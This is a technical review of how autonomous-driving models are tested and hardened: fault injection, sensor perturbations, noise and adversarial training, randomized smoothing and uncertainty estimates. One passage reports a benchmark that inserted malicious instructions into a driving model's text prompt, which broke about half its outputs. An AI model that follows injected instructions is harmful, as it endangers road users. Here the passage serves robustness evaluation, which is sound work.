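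Rubaiyat and colleagues narrowed the search by working backwards from the accidents. They listed three hazards: following too closely, stopping with nothing ahead, and leaving the lane. They then worked out which control action would cause each hazard, and when. Accelerating, for example, is dangerous when the car is already gaining on the vehicle ahead and its headway time (the gap divided by the car's own speed) is below a safe minimum, which they took as two to three seconds. They injected the fault only when those conditions held. For a car approaching the stopped lorry at 30 miles per hour, that means somewhere between 40 and 27 metres away. They compared every run with a fault-free one and logged the time of any hazard. This approach covered more hazards than random injection.

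A person still has to write that list. DriveFI, the tool in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), chooses the faults with a causal model instead. It works from a safety margin,

$$\delta = d_{\text{free}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{free}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs in order to stop. At 30 miles per hour on a dry road, 60 metres from the lorry, the margin is about 34 metres.

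A Bayesian network then links the system's variables, such as perceived distances and planned acceleration, and records which ones influence which and how strongly. With it, testers can calculate what the margin would have been if a fault $f$ had forced one variable to a wrong value. They look for situations $s$ where

$$\delta(s) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{\delta}\big(s \mid \mathrm{do}(f)\big) \le 0$$

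so the car was safe, and the model predicts that the fault would have made it unsafe. The "do" marks a forced value, as opposed to an observed one. In ordinary driving data, hard braking usually goes with an obstacle ahead. A fault that triggers the brakes has nothing to do with obstacles, and a model built on correlations alone would get its consequences wrong. Only the faults that pass this calculation go to the simulator.

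DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. The reported acceleration of 3,690 times is the ratio of about 615 days to four hours. However, the search covers only the variables and influences in the causal model. For instance, if the model has no link for a delayed image, the search will never select that fault.

Simulation alone also misses faults that depend on the computer in the car. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the real embedded computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the commands. Yuan and Kurdahi use this setup to drop camera frames, misalign sensors and flip bits in processor registers. The table gives success rates for a modular system in scenarios with hand-written faults.

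| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-curvature turn | 100.0% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

A tester who tried only vehicle following would call this system robust to dropped frames. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception, since a wrong control command goes directly to the steering or the brakes.

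FaultGene is a language model that rewrites a clean scenario to include a specified fault. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault, a factor of 72. The runs take as long as before, so the total time for a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types would fall from 440 hours to 203, a factor of only 2.16. For the modular system, 96 per cent of the generated tests compiled and 93 per cent of those ran, so about one in nine was unusable. The generated tests preserved the order of difficulty in the table, though they gave an overtaking success rate of 62.3 per cent when 10 per cent of frames were dropped.

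In a guided search, the share of tests that end in a crash doesn't measure how often a random fault on the road would cause one, because the search targets harmful faults. Yuan and Kurdahi trained their generator on scenarios in which the fault visibly degraded the driving, and DriveFI selects faults that it predicts will be dangerous.

### How current models fare

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model with 10 billion parameters. For each scene, it produces a path of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds and a short written explanation, such as that the car is slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. They ran it on 1,996 recorded drives with eight perturbations, applied to all cameras at once. The error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's.

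| Perturbation | Average error (2.00 m when clean) | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 | 39.0% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% |

Most of these increases in error are too small to mean much. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model a second time for another comparison, and the average error under noise of σ = 30 was 1.97 metres, lower than the 2.01 metres with clean input in the same set of runs. The two sets differed by 0.10 metres under the same noise, more than the effect of heavy fog in the first set. Only the two strongest noise levels clearly stand out from this variation. The error rose most in scenes with a stop signal, by up to 0.36 metres, and in scenes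 with a vehicle to follow, by up to 0.34 metres.

An average error can stay the same while individual paths change a lot, so they also compared each perturbed path with the clean one. The deviation averaged 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. These figures sound alarming, but they are not distances on the road. The formula takes the norm over all 64 points together,

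$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert \hat{p}_t^{\,\text{clean}} - \hat{p}_t^{\,\text{perturbed}} \rVert^2}$$

and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives the typical gap at one point. That is about 2.7 metres for changed explanations and 0.5 metres for unchanged ones. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and call it enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. By their own formula, it is a typical gap of about 0.6 metres. At σ = 70, 70.6 per cent of paths exceeded it, which is a lot of altered plans but not necessarily a lot of cars leaving their lane.

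Because the explanation and path are linked, a changed explanation might still serve as an alarm. At σ = 10 it caught 78.7 per cent of the deviations above the threshold, with false alarms on 4.1 per cent of the other cases. At σ = 70 it caught 63.3 per cent, with false alarms on 27.1 per cent. However, a car on the road has no clean image for comparison, and the wording alone gave no warning. The model's output described the lane ahead as clear in equally confident terms when the images were bad.

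The researchers also tried to repair the images with six standard filters, but none helped significantly. The filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been large and increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been small, which the researchers attributed to smoothing. This pattern may be partly an artefact, because when testers select the most extreme cases and measure them again, the new values tend to be closer to the average even if the filter does nothing.

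In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared several planners on nuScenes recordings. They simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, each at three severities. Every condition altered both camera and lidar data, except darkness, which altered only the camera data. They measured collisions over three seconds of planned driving. The relative score is the collision rate on perturbed data as a percentage of the rate on clean data.

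| Planner | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, perturbed | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.35–1.18% | 269–908% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.53–0.58% | 91–100% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.21–0.31% | 113–172% |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.14% | 0.16–0.25% | 109–172% |

OpenEMMA drives worst on clean data, and it has the best relative score only because its clean collision rate was so high. Even its lowest collision rate under perturbation is well above any that RoboDriveVLM recorded. UniAD's ninefold increase under motion blur starts from a rate of just 0.13 per cent, or about seven of the 5,689 frames. Adding lidar and radar to RoboDriveVLM lowered its collision rate under all six perturbations, which supports combining sensors, but under snow the gap was 0.04 percentage points, or about two frames in each pass through the data.

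Language-based planners sometimes produce text that no program can read as a path, and the usual collision rate leaves those cases out. In the same benchmark, Liao and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into the text prompt, and RoboDriveVLM gave an unusable answer for 2,916 frames, just over half. Its collision rate over the remaining frames fell to 0.10 per cent, lower than with clean input. Liao and colleagues try to correct for this by multiplying the relative score by one plus the share of unusable answers, but the corrected score was still 101 per cent, practically the same as with no damage. Testers should report the share of missing outputs separately, or count each one as a failure.

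### Passing by ignoring the cameras

A planner that doesn't use its camera images will pass every camera test, because perturbing the images doesn't change its output. It can still score well in an open-loop test by extrapolating the car's own motion. At a constant 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. If a stationary lorry is 60 metres ahead, a plan to continue straight at that speed counts as collision-free in a three-second test. Over 6.4 seconds, the same plan covers 86 metres and hits the lorry.

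If the human driver in a recording had already begun to brake, a planner can continue the braking from the car's recent speeds without having seen the lorry ahead. OpenEMMA receives five seconds of past speed and curvature along with one front image. Its average path error rose from 0.95 metres to between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under each of the six perturbations. The errors would probably vary more between perturbations if OpenEMMA relied on the image, so it may be planning mostly from the motion history.

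Driving models that answer questions in words have a similar weakness. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of questions about driving scenes balanced so that a model could not score well by always answering "going ahead". Across 12 models, the paper found that when the images were degraded or missing, many answers still sounded plausible but came from general knowledge or from hints in the question.

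Testers can check whether a planner relies on its cameras by blanking them completely. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) did this with its own planner on nuScenes. The path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and the collision rate from 0.09 to 1.83 per cent, so that planner does depend on camera input. If blanking the cameras had changed little, a good result under mild noise would not have been evidence of robustness.

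Another check is to compare the model with a planner that receives no images. For Alpamayo R1, Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a straight line at constant speed, which had an average error of 6.32 metres. The model's error under the heaviest noise was far lower, at 2.30 metres, which rules out extrapolation that simple. But the model also receives the car's recent motion, so it could be continuing a curve or a braking manoeuvre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest a comparison with AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without images. Closed-loop driving quickly reveals the weakness of such a planner. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that AD-MLP completed no routes successfully on Bench2Drive.

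### Passing by standing still

Closed-loop tests can also give misleadingly good results. A perturbation that makes the car freeze can lower its accident count, because a stationary car hits very little. Accidents per kilometre is hardly a better measure, since a car that stops early drives few kilometres, usually the easy ones near the start.

One of the agents in *S-RAF* had impressive robustness scores for many of its sensors but completed only 28 per cent of each route on average. A car that makes little progress can also score well on comfort, because it does not jerk while stationary.

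Reporting route completion alongside collisions exposes most of these cases, but it does not show whether a particular stop was right. When mud covers the camera, stopping may be what the designers intended. But a car that stops in a live lane because its planner is stuck may be hit from behind, which is why Rubaiyat and colleagues listed an unnecessary stop as a hazard. To tell these two kinds of stop apart, testers need to log whether an alarm preceded the stop, where the car stopped, and whether it drove on once they removed the perturbation.

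## Training the driving model on noisy data

Engineers can also perturb the sensor data while training the driving model. In the simplest version, they blur or darken the images from a recorded drive and keep the human driver's path as the correct answer. The model then learns to brake for a lorry even when the image is blurred. This is a form of data augmentation, and it requires no new recordings or labels.

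### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small random noise does to training. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, $y$ the right answer, and $n$ independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each input value. For small noise,

$$f(x+n) \approx f(x) + n^\top \nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^\top H n$$

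where the gradient $\nabla f$ gives the change in output per unit change in each input value, and $H$ holds the second derivatives. Now square the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of $n$ average to zero, and $n_i n_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ if $i = j$ and to zero otherwise, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+n)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 (f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

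The last term, in which $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the second derivatives, can be positive or negative. Bishop showed that to this order it vanishes at the best solution, because the errors there average to zero over the possible right answers for each input. The model has to be flexible enough to reach that solution, but it does not have to fit every example exactly. This leaves a penalty of $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$. (Bishop's formula has half of this because he defines the error with a factor of one half.) Training on slightly noisy data is therefore equivalent to training on clean data with a penalty for sensitivity to the input, and doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the penalty.

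For a linear model with one input, $f(x) = wx$, the result is exact for noise of any size:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+n)-y)^2\big] = (wx-y)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2, \qquad w^* = \frac{\overline{xy}}{\overline{x^2}+\sigma^2}$$

where the bars are averages over the training data. Suppose $x$ is the car's measured distance from the lane centre in metres, typically 0.2, and a human driver steers back by 10 degrees per metre. Then $\overline{x^2} = 0.04$ and $\overline{xy} = 0.4$, so clean training gives $w = 10$. Noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ metres gives $w = 0.4/0.05 = 8$. A measurement error of 10 centimetres now moves the steering by 0.8 degrees instead of 1, but the model also corrects real drift a fifth too weakly.

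A network with many inputs can reduce the noise penalty without weakening its response by spreading weight across those inputs. If $k$ pixels show the same lane edge and each has independent noise, the network can give each pixel a weight of $w/k$ instead of giving one pixel a weight of $w$. The total response stays the same, and the penalty falls from $\sigma^2 w^2$ to $\sigma^2 w^2/k$. Noise therefore pushes the network to combine evidence from many pixels instead of relying on a few, which is probably the best reason to expect noise injection to help.

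The derivation covers only small, independent noise with an average of zero, so it does not apply to heavy blur, a block of mud or a frozen image. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, also point out that realistic data tends to lie near a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible inputs, and that Gaussian noise almost always points away from that surface. Adding it to a street image produces the same street with static, not a plausible different street. They moved training points along the surface instead, which helped on strongly curved surfaces, but they tested only simple shapes such as a rolled-up sheet. For street images, engineers would first have to learn the surface from data.

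### Disturbing the car instead of the sensor

Adding sensor noise to training images changes how a scene looks but not where the car is on the road. A model trained only on good driving therefore has few examples of a car halfway out of its lane, however noisy the images are. Neural-network driving has had this problem from the start. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recall in *DART* that Dean Pomerleau's early self-driving car would steer towards the edge of the road and then be unable to recover.

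One way to teach a driving model to recover from errors is to add noise to the controls while a person demonstrates the task. The person has to correct each disturbance, so the recording includes examples of recovery. The training labels are the actions the person intended, without the added noise, so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce the noise.

Laskey and colleagues set the noise to match the errors that the trained model is likely to make. For a single control such as steering, the variance is

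$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat{\pi}(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big)^2$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the command of a model trained on the demonstrations so far and $\pi^*$ is the person's. If the two typically differ by 2 degrees, the next demonstrations get 2 degrees of noise. A further step rescales the noise to an estimate of the final model's error, and the cycle repeats.

The main alternative, DAgger, lets the half-trained model take control while the person indicates what it should have done. This produces realistic mistakes but can be dangerous. On a simulated humanoid walker, DAgger's training runs received 80 per cent less reward than the demonstrator's, while DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5 per cent. When four people trained a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, it did 62 per cent better on average with DART than with plain imitation. Laskey and colleagues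 did not test cars, and their theory assumes that the noise does not change how the person behaves, which may not hold for a driver whose steering wheel is being disturbed.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at Waymo, altered recorded drives instead of disturbing a real driver. Their model, ChauffeurNet, planned from a top-down drawing of the scene rather than camera images. They shifted the car sideways and turned it at one point in its path, then fitted a smooth curve back to where the human driver had ended up. With a camera-based model, engineers would also have to generate the view from the shifted position. The Waymo researchers added the altered examples, along with extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, because plain imitation had not worked well enough even with 30 million examples of ordinary driving.

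In their 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a small driving network to handle sensor noise and recover from its own errors. The network drove on new simulated roads with perturbed images while a conventional controller computed the correct command in the background. When the network's errors made it drift, the recordings included the commands needed to get back. After one further round of training, its failures on separate test roads fell from 12 to 6 in simulated fog, from 8 to 3 in rain and from 9 to 3 in snow.

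The added noise can't account for all of this improvement. Failures in clear weather also fell, from 5 to 3, probably because the network had trained on more roads, and the training perturbations already included fog and snow filters. The success rate in dark, overcast weather reportedly rose from 5 to 85 per cent, but the first figure is probably a misprint, since the seven failures reported alongside it imply a rate of about 50 per cent.

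### Ten families of driving model under one protocol

The most thorough test of noise training on current driving models comes from Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*. They ran ten families of driving VLA, and one planner without a language model, on shared software. Most of their perturbation results come from NAVSIM, with 12,146 scenes from 136 recorded drives. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan from 0 to 100 with a measure called PDMS:

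$$\mathrm{PDMS} = 100 \cdot \mathrm{NC} \cdot \mathrm{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

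Fu and colleagues used Gaussian blur with a radius of 4 pixels and a halving of brightness in both training and testing. They used motion blur over 15 pixels, heavy JPEG compression, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 255-step brightness scale only for testing. Another test-only group consisted of fog, rain, snow and overexposure. They perturbed every image given to a model so that it could not rely on a clean frame. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole drives, since scenes from the same drive resemble each other.

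The table shows existing models, with the average number of PDMS points that each lost.

| Model | Clean PDMS | Blur and dimming | Motion blur, JPEG and noise | Fog, rain, snow and overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 2.53 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 1.44 | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 2.25 | 1.60 | 6.78 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 7.18 | 4.48 | 19.02 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 1.84 |
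| NoRD, imitation only | 76.57 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 2.07 |

AutoVLA has a slightly higher clean score than OneVL, but its score drops ten times as much in bad weather. Fu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much perturbations change the models' ranking. Tau is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs, so a value of 1 means the ranking is unchanged. In snow, 17 of 55 pairs swapped, so tau was $(38-17)/55 = 0.38$.

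The conclusion that clean accuracy does not predict robustness is a little too strong. Tau between the clean and perturbed rankings was 0.85 under Gaussian noise and overexposure, and 0.78 for the average over all nine perturbations. The clean ranking predicts performance fairly well under mild damage but poorly under fog, rain and snow. The top scores are also so close that small choices in scoring matter. Some papers report the best of several plans, chosen using the correct answer. With six plans, this adds 0.90 to 1.34 points for most of the planners tested, more than the 0.83-point gap between the best and fifth-best existing models.

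NoRD's losses are small because it relies less on its cameras, so they are weak evidence of robustness. When Fu and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey, the version of NoRD trained only by imitation lost 18.6 points, while AutoVLA and one of the group's own models lost 43.3 to 49.6.

### What the augmentation gained and what reinforcement learning took back

Fu and colleagues started from the smaller version of ReCogDrive, which is built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. They trained one copy to imitate human drivers using clean images, and another using equal parts clean, blurred and darkened images. Adding the degraded images cut the average drop in score under blur and dimming from 2.20 points to 0.38, and the score on clean images stayed the same.

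Training on perturbed data reduced the loss by 0.61 points on the three perturbations kept out of training, in the one training run analysed this way. Almost all of the improvement came from motion blur, which is similar to the blur in the training data. Noise and compression did about as much harm as before.

Many driving models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out plans and learns from their scores. In the variant used here, GRPO, the model proposes eight plans for a scene, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. This stage used only clean images and raised the clean score by about 4 points, but the augmented model's loss under blur and dimming grew from 0.38 to 0.84. Under blur, the model kept up its progress but left less time before a possible collision and caused more collisions.

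| Training | Clean PDMS | Loss, blur and dimming | Loss, motion blur, JPEG and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: clean imitation, then reinforcement | 91.02 | 2.42 | 1.77 |
| Small model: augmented imitation only | 86.82 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Small model: augmented imitation, then reinforcement | 91.05 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| ReCogDrive-8B: clean imitation, then reinforcement | 90.91 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
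| DriveBase-8B: augmented imitation, then reinforcement | 91.24 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DriveBase+: as DriveBase-8B, with the language model also adapted | 91.27 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Perturbing the images during reinforcement learning too helped a model that had learned only from clean images, but in a development test on the augmented model it more than doubled the loss under blur and dimming. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model should learn robustness before reinforcement learning. However, one of their variants trained the model to reproduce, from a perturbed image, its best plan for the clean version of the same scene. This reduced the loss under blur and dimming to 0.19 points whether or not the model had seen augmented images first, although the clean score dropped by half a point if it had not.

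The final recipe, DriveBase+, fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter language model on augmented images, through a small set of added weights, before reinforcement learning. Compared with ReCogDrive-8B, the best earlier model on clean images, it cut the average loss by 71.6 per cent (0.78 points) on the perturbations used in training and by 32.6 per cent (0.29 points) on the three that were not. The DriveBase-8B results show that most of the first cut came from imitation learning on augmented images. Adapting the language model added about 0.2 points.

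The benefit is clearer under stronger image damage. At a blur radius of 6, larger than any in training, ReCogDrive-8B lost 4.41 points and DriveBase+ lost 1.34. Of ReCogDrive-8B's plans, 7.80 per cent scored zero, compared with 4.69 per cent of DriveBase+'s. DriveBase+ still relied on its cameras, since it lost 38 points on grey images.

In synthetic fog, rain, snow and overexposure, however, DriveBase+ lost 2.36 points on average, hardly less than ReCogDrive-8B's 2.53, and Qwen-Drive lost only 1.00 without this recipe. Reinforcement learning can also make successive plans less consistent, which PDMS doesn't measure. A newer version of NAVSIM does, and on its consistency score ReCogDrive's two sizes fell from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 after reinforcement learning. DriveBase+ scored 22.8. All these tests are open-loop, so they can't show whether a car that keeps changing its plan would still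 drive safely with blurred images.

### Why the benefit seldom spreads

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) had found the same pattern in image recognition years earlier. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, they trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks beat people on the exact distortion used in training but did very badly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not protect them against uniform noise, though the two look much alike to a person.

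Yin and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation based on spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Fine detail, such as road texture, is high-frequency, while the gradual change in brightness across the sky is low-frequency. Training on Gaussian noise made networks rely less on fine detail. This helped against other noise and many kinds of blur, which spoil that detail, but made the networks worse in fog and low contrast, which alter the low frequencies.

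This fits what Fu and colleagues saw with blur. A model trained on one kind of blur learns to manage without fine detail, and motion blur also removes fine detail, though only in one direction. Heavy compression adds false edges between blocks, and learning to manage without real edges doesn't help a model recognise false ones. However, their augmentation did not worsen performance in fog. After reinforcement learning, the small model lost 1.99 points in fog with augmentation and 2.63 without it.

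Variety in the training perturbations seems to help. When Fu and colleagues added motion blur, compression and noise to the training of DriveBase+, its average loss in weather fell by 0.31 points, though none of these additions imitates weather. The same additions did not help a version whose language model stayed fixed. Engineers should therefore train on several unrelated kinds of perturbation and reserve at least one other kind for testing, because a good score may otherwise only show that the model has learned to handle the filters used in training.

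### Learning which sensor to trust

When mud covers part of the camera lens, a car that also has lidar can use the lidar for the missing part of the scene and keep using the clean part of the image. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, used noise injection to teach a network to do this.

Their training software applies one of eight camera faults or five lidar faults, and records a mask $M$ that runs from 0 for an untouched pixel to 1 for a destroyed one. The mask solves a problem with ordinary augmentation, which demands the right answer even where the damage has removed all evidence for it. Here the penalty for a wrong answer at each pixel shrinks in proportion to $1-M$. The network also predicts a variance $V$ for each pixel, meaning how unreliable its output is there, and training pulls the prediction towards

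$$\log V_{\text{target}} = \log V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha M$$

With $\alpha = 3$, a destroyed pixel should get $e^3$, or about 20 times, the variance of the same pixel in the clean image.

The network then multiplies the features in each cell of the image or lidar grid by $e^{-\eta V}$, where $\eta$ is a learned positive number, so unreliable cells (those with high $V$) contribute little to the plan. A second weight sets the overall share of each sensor, with a minimum of 0.15 so that neither is ignored.

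Tao and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with a fault that lasted the whole route. The table gives the driving score, from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation over three runs. TransFuser is an established model that combines data from the sensors without estimating their condition.

| Fusion method | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
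|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| Variance-guided | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

The variance-guided system performed best in every condition, but with three runs and this much spread, each difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The 13.7-point lead with both sensors damaged is fairly convincing, but the 8.5-point lead with damaged lidar could be partly luck.

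The cause of the lead is also uncertain. The test faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, though with new random seeds and some higher severities. Tao and colleagues do not say clearly whether TransFuser also trained on faults. If it didn't, some of the lead comes from ordinary augmentation. They give no driving score for undamaged sensors, so it is unknown whether the method worsens normal driving. They also did not test a car that ignores the damaged camera and drives on lidar alone, although such a car could not see traffic lights.

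Switching off the weighting inside the trained network raised the median error of the planned path from about 0.3 metres to 1.3 when about half of both sensors' data was damaged. This shows that the network depends on the weights, but it was never trained without them, so the comparison exaggerates their value.

The variance estimates are unreliable in some cases. A shift in colour raised the camera's variance by only 10 per cent. Total loss of the lidar signal cut the lidar's share of the weight by 0.47, while total loss of the camera image cut the camera's share by only 0.11. As damage to both sensors increased, the network gave the camera more weight because its lidar variance reacts more strongly, although a car in that state should rely on neither sensor.

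Tao and colleagues ran into a problem when training on batches of half clean and half damaged data. Many networks contain BatchNorm layers, which rescale signals using running averages from training. On mixed batches, these averages fit neither kind of data, and the predicted variance could collapse to its minimum when the damage was severe. They prevented this by freezing the averages before the mixed training began.

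### Random noise and worst-case noise

None of the perturbations so far target the model's weaknesses. An attacker can choose the perturbation that does the most harm, and this matters more when an image has many values. In a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$ with $d$ inputs, random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and typically changes the output by $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. A perturbation with the same norm, aimed along $w$, changes it by $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w\rVert$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the aimed perturbation changes the output about 388 times as much. Passing a test with random noise is therefore no evidence of safety against an attacker.

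Adversarial training prepares a model for aimed perturbations by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for its error and $\varepsilon$ for the largest perturbation allowed. For each training image, the software first searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that hurts most, usually by taking several steps along the gradient, and then trains the network on the result. The search makes training several times slower, and it protects only against the kind and size of perturbation in the formula. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, like Gaussian noise, made networks worse in fog and low contrast.

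Randomized smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against aimed perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many noisy copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and take the most common answer. If the top class has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation with a total length below

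$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change that answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier has to give steady answers on noisy images for this to work, so engineers usually train it on the same noise.

For $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is 0.58. A change of this length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by $0.58/388 \approx 0.0015$, less than half a step on the usual 255-step scale. If a splash of mud changes a 10 by 10 pixel patch by 0.5 in each colour, the change has a length of $0.5\sqrt{300} \approx 8.7$, about 15 times the radius.

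The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. To establish with 99.9 per cent confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, the software must classify about 690 noisy copies of a single image and get the same answer for all of them. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so if the classifier misclassifies a lorry as a bridge in the clean image, it will make the same mistake anywhere within that radius.

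## Giving the driving model an estimate of its own uncertainty

Training on perturbed data still leaves some failures, so the driving model also needs a running estimate of how reliable its output is. Engineers can calculate this estimate in several ways, which differ in how much computation they require and which failures they miss.

### From ability graphs to uncertainty estimates

The idea of a vehicle that monitors its own limits is older than today's driving models. Researchers had set out requirements for such monitoring more than three decades before *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) reviewed the field. The engineer Markus Maurer later took up these ideas and wrote that a vehicle needs "a model of itself in order to react responsibly". His group at the Technical University of Braunschweig developed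 this into skill and ability graphs. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik et al., 2017) defines a skill as an activity the vehicle has to carry out, such as keeping to its lane, and an ability as how well it can currently do so. The graph connects each skill to the others it depends on, down to the sensors and brakes.

Their example is an unmanned vehicle that protects road workers on a motorway's hard shoulder. It must stay at least 0.28 metres from the lane marking on its left, so its steering controller may overshoot by no more than that. On the road, software compares the controller's performance with this limit and passes any shortfall up the graph. The 2020 paper expresses the result as a restriction on what the car may do:

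$$A_{\text{adm}} = A_{\text{env}} \cap A_{\text{int}}$$

Here $A_{\text{env}}$ contains the manoeuvres that the surroundings allow, and $A_{\text{int}}$ contains those that the car's current abilities allow. If the rear sensors fail, $A_{\text{int}}$ no longer contains lane changes, even if the next lane is empty.

In this literature, "self-awareness" means a computed estimate of the system's own limits, not consciousness. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) uses the word the same way.

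Experts build these graphs by hand, which Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues call error-prone in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (2021). As of 2024, no graph covered every ability needed on public roads, according to *How to Drive* (2024). The graph also needs a quality figure for each ability. Engineers can measure a steering controller's overshoot while the car drives, but they can't check a neural network's view of a new scene because they don't have the correct answer on the road, so the network's figure has to come from an uncertainty estimate.

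### Predicting the size of the error

The cheapest method gives the network an extra output for the variance of its own error. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, do this for detectors that place 3D boxes around objects. For each coordinate of a box's centre, training minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^2\,\mathrm{e}^{-u} + u\right), \qquad u = \log \sigma^2$$

where $e$ is the error in metres and $\sigma^2$ the predicted variance. If the network predicts a small variance and then makes a large error, the first term grows. If it always predicts a large variance, the second term grows. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error for inputs of that kind. If the typical distance error is 0.5 metres in clear images and 3 metres in foggy ones, the network should learn to output those two values of $\sigma$.

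Having the network predict a variance takes one pass and very little extra computation. But the variance mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, because the network learns to predict the size of its errors on the training data. If that data contained no overturned lorries, the variance it predicts for one could be anything.

### Measuring disagreement

Comparing several networks that all fit the training data makes epistemic uncertainty easier to see. The networks should agree on inputs for which the data determines the answer, and may disagree on others.

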